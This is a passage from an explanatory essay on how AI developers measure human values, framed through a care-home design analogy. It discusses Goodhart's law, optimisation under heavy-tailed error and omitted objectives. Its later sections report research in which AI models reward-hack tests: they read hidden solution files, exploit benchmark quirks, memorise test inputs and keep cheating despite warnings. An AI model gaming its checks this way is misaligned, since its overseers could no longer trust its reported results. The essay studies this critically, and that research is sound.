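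The person who wrote the second letter may want company more, but the scores don't show that she wants it twice as much. Researchers could just as well set zero halfway between the two averages, at 2.7 on the current scale. The letters would then score 0.3 and 3.3, and the second score would be eleven times the first.

The unit is arbitrary too. At some stages in many networks, a programmer can multiply one of the numbers by ten and divide the weight that the next stage gives it by ten without changing the model's text. If she does this to the first number, the direction (4, 3) becomes (40, 3). Another trait's direction changes from (3, −4) to (30, −4), and the angle between the two falls from 90 degrees to about 12. Something similar happened to a resident's want when the architect counted visits by the month instead of the week.

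Even if activation had a natural unit, that unit wouldn't measure desire, because the vector describes how a model represents text about wanting company. A lonely resident who writes cheerful letters would get a low score. Ann and Ben could get scores in the same unit, but comparing the scores would only compare their letters, and the architect still wouldn't know which of them wanted the music room or the workshop more.

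Such a direction can still give a useful rough ranking. Developers can use it to find answers that seem unusually cold, or add it to the activations and check whether the answers become warmer. They also need to check what it tracks. If people who want company also write longer letters, the direction may partly track length. Developers can test for this with short letters from people who want company and long letters from people who don't.

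### Choosing a different aim

Some critics think developers are looking for the wrong thing. Smart and colleagues distinguish *measurable* values, which researchers can record as data with almost no loss of precision, from *immeasurable* ones, which nobody can quantify precisely. Of the 94 papers they examined, 90 per cent treated values as measurable, although 79 per cent neither defined nor described what they meant by values. In 82 per cent of the papers, preferences were used as a proxy for values.

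These percentages probably exaggerate how common the habit is. Smart and colleagues began with four well-known papers, mostly about learning from human feedback, and collected others that cited them, which helps explain why most of the sample relied on preferences. Two people classified each paper, and they agreed about 89 per cent of the time on whether it treated values as measurable. But they would have agreed 82 per cent of the time if each had labelled papers at random, choosing "measurable" for 90 per cent of them.

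The complaint about undefined values is fair, but the distinction leaves out values that people can use to rank things without a unit of measurement. A developer who thinks kindness can't be measured can still ask people which of two answers is kinder. The developer would be wrong, though, to treat a score fitted to people's choices as an amount of kindness.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a broader criticism. They attribute four assumptions to the usual approach, though not every researcher accepts all of them:

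| Assumption | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent | People depart from this in systematic ways, and they construct preferences from reasons and values |
| A rational agent maximises expected utility, and developers should design AI systems to do so | An agent can be rational without doing this, and the theory doesn't say which preferences are acceptable |
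| An AI system serves one person by satisfying her preferences as far as possible | Preferences change over time and between situations |
| It serves many people by satisfying their combined preferences | Combining them hides disagreements, and confuses people's judgements about a particular rule with their overall preferences |

They think that learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. In other cases, they want AI systems to meet standards suited to their social roles, so a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does. They also want everyone with a stake to negotiate and agree on those standards.

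This would help with Ana. If she asks the chatbot at night how to get extra tablets, a system that satisfied her present preference would tell her. Pharmacists already have standards for such requests, so a chatbot in a pharmacist's role could refuse to help her exceed the prescription and offer her the clinic's night number, without anyone having to measure her craving against her wish to stop.

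The proposal is less helpful for a general-purpose assistant, because that role has no such history. The role's standards would also be in words, and the graders' disagreements suggest how much words can leave open. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) give the example of a polluting factory that also brings jobs. One person defends it as good for the community, and another opposes it as bad for the community. The two could easily agree on a principle about serving the community and then apply it in opposite ways. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) similarly observe in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, that guidelines too often state values in non-specific language, which developers then have to interpret for each system.

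It is also hard to get everyone with a stake to agree. The constitution and the Model Spec resemble standards for an assistant, but the companies published them as their own. Anthropic had earlier tried to involve the public. As He and colleagues describe, about 1,000 American adults proposed over 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. One statement was that AI should accept people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that nobody should train it on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The developers filtered out many conflicts, but some remained. Voting showed which statements had support, but people who vote on separate statements don't have to work out what should happen when two conflict. Negotiation might do better, though it would be slow, and somebody would have to decide who takes part.

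In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) lists "Values are vague" first among three obstacles to aligning highly capable AI agents, and includes under it both the difficulty of defining values and the question of whose values to use. It would be better to separate these, because a sharper definition may solve the first problem without solving the second. Minai concludes that perfect alignment is impossible even in principle, and that developers should have a more modest aim, which is behaviour that is almost always acceptable, though not necessarily the best, to almost everyone it affects. This is Simon's satisficing applied to a machine, and it requires much less exact knowledge of what people want than finding the best behaviour would.

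Minai compares this with what people expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals. But a chatbot can talk to far more people than any human. If it gives a million answers a day and 99.9 per cent are acceptable, it gives a thousand unacceptable ones. Under an "almost always" standard, a rude reply and a recommendation of a fatal dose of medicine also each count as one failure. The charity would need separate limits for the two, much as Anthropic's constitution outright prohibits help with biological weapons and leaves most other matters to judgement.

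## Checking that the measure still tracks what people care about

Suppose the home has been open for a year, and the charity wants to know whether the kitchen and lounge give residents the company the architect intended. Long interviews would take weeks, so the manager proposes using the hours each resident spends in the shared rooms each week as a proxy. Door sensors can count these hours to the minute.

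The count may be exact and still be a poor measure of company. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on tests of language models, calls the property at stake *construct validity*, the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing behind it. The manager can check it with four questions, in this order:

1. Does the measure cover the concept?
2. Does it agree with independent measures?
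3. Does it predict what it should?
4. Does it keep doing so after people or machines aim at it?

### Coverage, agreement and prediction

The manager can check whether the measure covers what residents care about by asking them what company means to them before she mentions the sensors. The measure fails if they name things it can't detect, such as a weekly phone call to a sister. It also fails if it counts hours spent without company, as when a resident sits alone in the lounge because her bedroom is cold.

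Next, the manager can compare the hours with the warden's ranking of who is lonely and with residents' own answers. If the hours put Ruth among the most sociable and both other sources put her among the loneliest, at least one of the three is wrong. The hours should also agree more closely with these sources than with measures of unrelated things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that if scores on one mathematics test correlate no better with another mathematics test than with a geography quiz, there is little reason to say that either mathematics test measures mathematics. Similarly, if the hours follow the temperature of the bedrooms as closely as they follow the residents' answers, the sensors may mostly be measuring the heating.

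Tests of *reward hacking* often fail this check. A system hacks its reward when it raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) gave four AI models two existing tests of this behaviour. The models cheated on 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks in the first test and on at most 2 per cent in the second. On a third test, which the researchers built themselves, GLM-5.2 cheated more often than the other three models, although it had cheated least on the first. They conclude that their test measures a distinct behaviour. That seems right, and it means that nobody should quote a result from any one of the three tests as a model's general tendency to cheat.

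The third check is whether the hours predict something the manager cares about, such as who will say next winter that they are lonely. A measure can pass for years and then fail when conditions change, as flight criteria developed for aircraft controlled by rods and cables did when aircraft began to use computerized controls.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolating these horizons greatly overstates what AI can do in real research at OpenAI and Google, partly because the test tasks are ones a computer can mark as right or wrong. METR's later results give him some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports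 that METR has added tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The horizons may still be accurate for the kind of task METR first used, in which case the mistake would be applying them to other work.

### What selection does to a good measure

A measure that passes three checks can still fail the fourth. This problem is called *Goodhart's law*. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, if the charity paid the warden a bonus for every shared hour, she could earn it by turning down the heating in the bedrooms so that people left them to keep warm.

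Measures also mislead when nobody cheats, because somebody picks the highest score. Suppose a program draws 1,000 designs for the architect and scores each one. The score is the design's true value to the residents plus an unrelated error. The value and the error each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The best of the 1,000 designs will have a true value of about 3.2 on average. The scores are more spread out than the values, with a standard deviation of √2 or about 1.41, so the highest score will be about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winning score. The architect therefore gets a design with a true value of about 2.3, which is much better than a design picked at random would have but only half of the winning score.

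The gap between the winner's score and its true value grows as she draws more designs. With only three designs, the winner would score about 1.2 and have a true value of about 0.6, a gap of 0.6 rather than 2.3. But the winner's true value also rises with more designs, so with errors like these it is still worth drawing more.

Very large errors can remove that gain, making a measure useless for finding the best design even when it is very accurate for ordinary ones. Suppose 999 designs score exactly what they are worth, and one scores 10 too high because of a misplaced decimal point. That design will almost certainly get the top score, but its true value is 0 on average, no better than a random pick. The correlation between score and value across all 1,000 designs is still about 0.95, compared with only 0.71 in the bell-curve example.

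Errors have *heavy tails* when extreme ones are much more common than on a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, demanding ever higher scores eventually brings the expected true value back down to the average. If the errors instead have light tails and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising.

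El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation between score and value is ρ, select at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping about the top half, and with 0.99, the top 14 per cent. An architect who picks the highest-scoring of three plans would need a correlation of about 0.95. The rule is far too cautious if the errors follow a bell curve, but she may not know whether they do.

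Selecting designs by score can make the result worse, not just waste effort, if the largest errors in the scores occur in bad designs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which choosing higher scores drives the true value towards its minimum. Something like this could happen if the program scored designs by how easily a wheelchair can turn in each room, because a lounge with no furniture would get the highest score.

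### When the objective leaves something out

The empty lounge scores well because the program ignores chairs. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about such omissions.

A small example shows how it works. The architect has 240 square metres to divide between the lounge and twelve bedrooms. Suppose the value to the residents is the logarithm of the lounge's area plus the logarithm of the bedrooms' total area, so that halving either does the same harm. A program that knows only about the lounge moves the wall step by step:

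| Lounge (m²) | Bedrooms (m²) | Program's score | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 180 | 4.09 | 9.29 |
| 120 | 120 | 4.79 | 9.57 |
| 220 | 20 | 5.39 | 8.39 |
| 239 | 1 | 5.48 | 5.48 |

The residents gain at first because the lounge was too small. After the second row, the bedroom space they lose is worth more to them than the lounge space they gain, but the score keeps rising. As the bedrooms shrink towards nothing, the value falls without limit.

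The theorem assumes that:

- People value several things, and more of each is always better.
- Resources are limited, and more of anything uses some of them up.
- The objective rises with the things it includes, omits at least one and never changes.
- The system pushes the objective as high as it can go.
- A large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. (More exactly, the possible outcomes that reach any given level of value form a closed and bounded set.)

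Under these conditions, the system will end up with an outcome at least as bad as any you could name, provided that something the objective omits can fall far enough. This is true whichever things the designer chose to include. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a program that recommends posts to users. The program is designed to increase advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, but not variety or the community's well-being. Total value rises for a while and then drops below its starting level, and the same happens with any other pair of aims.

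The theorem concerns where the process ends, so it doesn't show how soon the architect should stop. Its last proviso matters a lot in practice, because a rule that each bedroom must have at least 10 square metres would stop the program at the second row, which is the best division available. The theorem also assumes that the system can trade away whatever the objective omits. If thick walls bring both quiet and warmth, a program that optimizes only for quiet may also keep the residents warm.

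### Whether value is fragile

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that a future shaped by goals without a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals would contain "almost nothing of worth". He imagines a mind that has nearly all of human value but lacks boredom, so it replays one excellent experience forever. Another knows which feelings people enjoy but not that those feelings should be about something real, so it feels as though it is making discoveries and helping friends while doing neither. Yudkowsky doesn't think every omission would be fatal, but he thinks more than one would be, even on its own.

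The researcher Katja Grace is not convinced by these examples, because they involve a person who writes a description of value and forgets an entire item, much as someone describing a face might forget that it has nostrils. A program that learns from many pictures of faces doesn't make that kind of mistake, and the faces it produces usually look right. She expects learned values to have similarly mild flaws. She also thinks much depends on whether an AI system takes over suddenly. If it doesn't, people can keep correcting it, as laws and social pressure already correct companies and individuals whose aims differ from everyone else's.

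Grace makes a good point about learning, but the more relevant test is the picture a powerful search would find if it looked for the highest possible score, rather than a picture that looks right most of the time. The decimal-point example shows how different that picture can be from a typical one.

Two kinds of evidence would help settle the dispute. First, researchers could train several measures of what people value, some on more data than others, and have a program search hard for whatever scores highest on each. People who took no part in the training would then judge what it finds. If the results stay good under harder search, and small faults in the measure do only small harm, Grace is probably right. If small faults keep leading to worthless results, Yudkowsky's claim looks stronger. Second, researchers could compare how long people take to notice and repair a fault with how quickly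 the system gains influence.

Kwa and colleagues have done a small part of the first test. They found that the scores a reward model gave to 16,000 chatbot answers roughly followed a bell curve. Even a search for unusually high-scoring text found only modest scores. This slightly favours Grace's view, since light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors. But the reward model was small by today's standards, and Kwa and colleagues think its errors are probably not independent of true value. Nobody can yet run the test with a system as capable as the ones Yudkowsky has in mind.

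### Passing without doing the task

Tests of today's systems show what happens when a capable program aims at an imperfect score. Roth and colleagues left the solutions and the grading tests in a folder the model could open, and recorded whenever it opened them. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave models data with a quirk that raises the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing runs for passes the model hadn't earned. Often the model had found the official solution in the saved history of the project it was meant to repair. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports newer results from the security company Gray Swan.

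| Source | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | Tasks in which the model opened the files, after a general warning against exploits | GPT-5.6 Sol 16%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 60% |
| Prasad and colleagues | Runs that relied on the quirk, across seven models | 57% |
| Luo and colleagues | Passed tasks with a deliberate exploit, on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro | Anthropic: Opus 4.7 24%, Fable 5 73%, Fable 5.1 11%. OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol 68%, GPT-6 Astra 0% |
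| Fakti.bg | Reward hacking across 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |

Comparing figures from different rows would be a mistake. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against pooling such rates and says a defensible report should state what it counts, whether the model could see the tests, how many runs there were, how the researchers identified an exploit, and whether the behaviour continues once they close the loophole. A model's opportunity to cheat can by itself greatly affect how often it does so. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of tasks and over 43 times as often on another, perhaps because it could read the whole scoring program in the second set.

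The fall in cheating from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is encouraging, though Luo and colleagues warn that the test conditions weren't identical. Fable 5.1 also passed fewer tasks, and the count excludes tasks that a model fails. That explains only a little of the fall, because Fable 5 had cheated on 67 per cent of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

Telling a model not to cheat works better in some cases than in others. Without any warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 35 per cent of tasks. The general warning cut this to 16 per cent, and telling it to avoid solution and test files cut it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more often with the general warning than without one, and still cheated in 16 per cent of tasks when told not to read that particular folder. In BaitBench, a rule against shortcuts lowered the average rate only from 60 to 54 per cent. Designers also can't give an exact warning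 about a loophole they don't know about.

It is harder to say how much of a misleading score comes from cheating. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, such as building a database. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own but not the tests that combined features. Nearly all of them did almost perfectly on the visible tests and much worse on the hidden ones. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in the size of the program. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, but a programmer who tried and failed to make the features work together would leave a similar gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits this explanation. Either way, the visible score overstates how well the program works.

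### Eleven hours or 270

The definition of cheating can decide the result of a measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, and it detected more of this than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one case the model dug out hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

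| How METR counted cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Every row uses the same model and the same attempts, but the last figure is about 24 times the first. On METR's original chart, horizons doubled every four months, so the choice of rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

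The usual rule seems best for someone who wants to give the model a long task and have it done. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model passes, which mainly interests someone repairing the test. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, so it is less neutral than it sounds.

METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other test scores and the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is a reasonable use of inexact knowledge because the conclusion doesn't depend on choosing one of them.

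Rates of change can be more reliable than levels. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that grew with task length could distort the growth rate, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to rule one out.

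### Comparing the remedies

The architect's 1,000 designs give a rough idea of what some remedies cost. The figures are the average true value of the design she ends up with:

| How she chooses | Bell-curve errors | One error of 10 in each measure |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 2.3 | 0 |
| At random from the 100 highest scores | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Highest median of three independent measures | 2.7 | 3.2 |

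Using several measures works best here because when one gives a design a wild score, the other two give it a sensible one. This works only if the measures have different faults. If three questionnaires ask only what residents want now, all three will miss Ruth's interest in the garden. It also helps to hide one measure from whoever is aiming at the others, as BaitBench did. But once people start choosing designs by the hidden measure, it becomes a target too.

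Picking at random from the top 100 limits optimisation. It gives up about half the gain when errors are mild, but saves most of it when one is extreme. Kwa and colleagues show that another limit, the usual penalty on a chatbot for departing from its earlier behaviour, may not be enough if errors have heavy tails. Suppose the chatbot answers as before 999 times in 1,000, and once gives an answer that scores 10,000 too high. Its average score rises by 10, the penalty may stay small, and the answers are no better. A cap on the score would prevent this.

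Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other limits. The first is to have the system leave everything outside its objective unchanged. Every gain in the objective is then a real gain, but somebody has to know what to protect. The second is to have people keep revising the objective to include whatever matters most at the time. This works in their model if the system wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to react. The architect could do the same by moving the lounge wall one metre at a time and asking the residents before each move.

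Of these remedies, only fresh human judgement is likely to find something that nobody thought to measure. Each year, the manager could ask a few residents an open question about their lives before she looks at the sensor data. Human judgement is slow, though, and judges differ. When two members of Luo's team independently labelled 39 runs as earned or unearned, they agreed on 34, but this was only a quarter of the way from the agreement expected by chance to perfect agreement. Judges also need to look again after every repair. In one of the team's cases, a patch blocked the recorded exploit, but the protected information was still available by another route.

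The charity could also choose not to measure company, so that nobody would turn down the heating to raise a score. But if it still measured costs and floor space, anyone trying to improve those numbers could sacrifice company to do it, just as the program sacrificed the bedrooms. Leaving something unmeasured protects it only if a person who cares about it can reject the result.

People do this for each other all the time. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI system's objective to a contract, which can never list everything, and argues that developers will have to build systems that count it against an action if a community regards it as wrong. A decent builder wouldn't bury rubble under Ruth's flower bed, even though the architect's contract doesn't forbid it. Until programs are that dependable, the charity could use the door sensors to plan the cleaning, pay nobody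 a bonus for the hours, and let the residents veto any change to the lounge.
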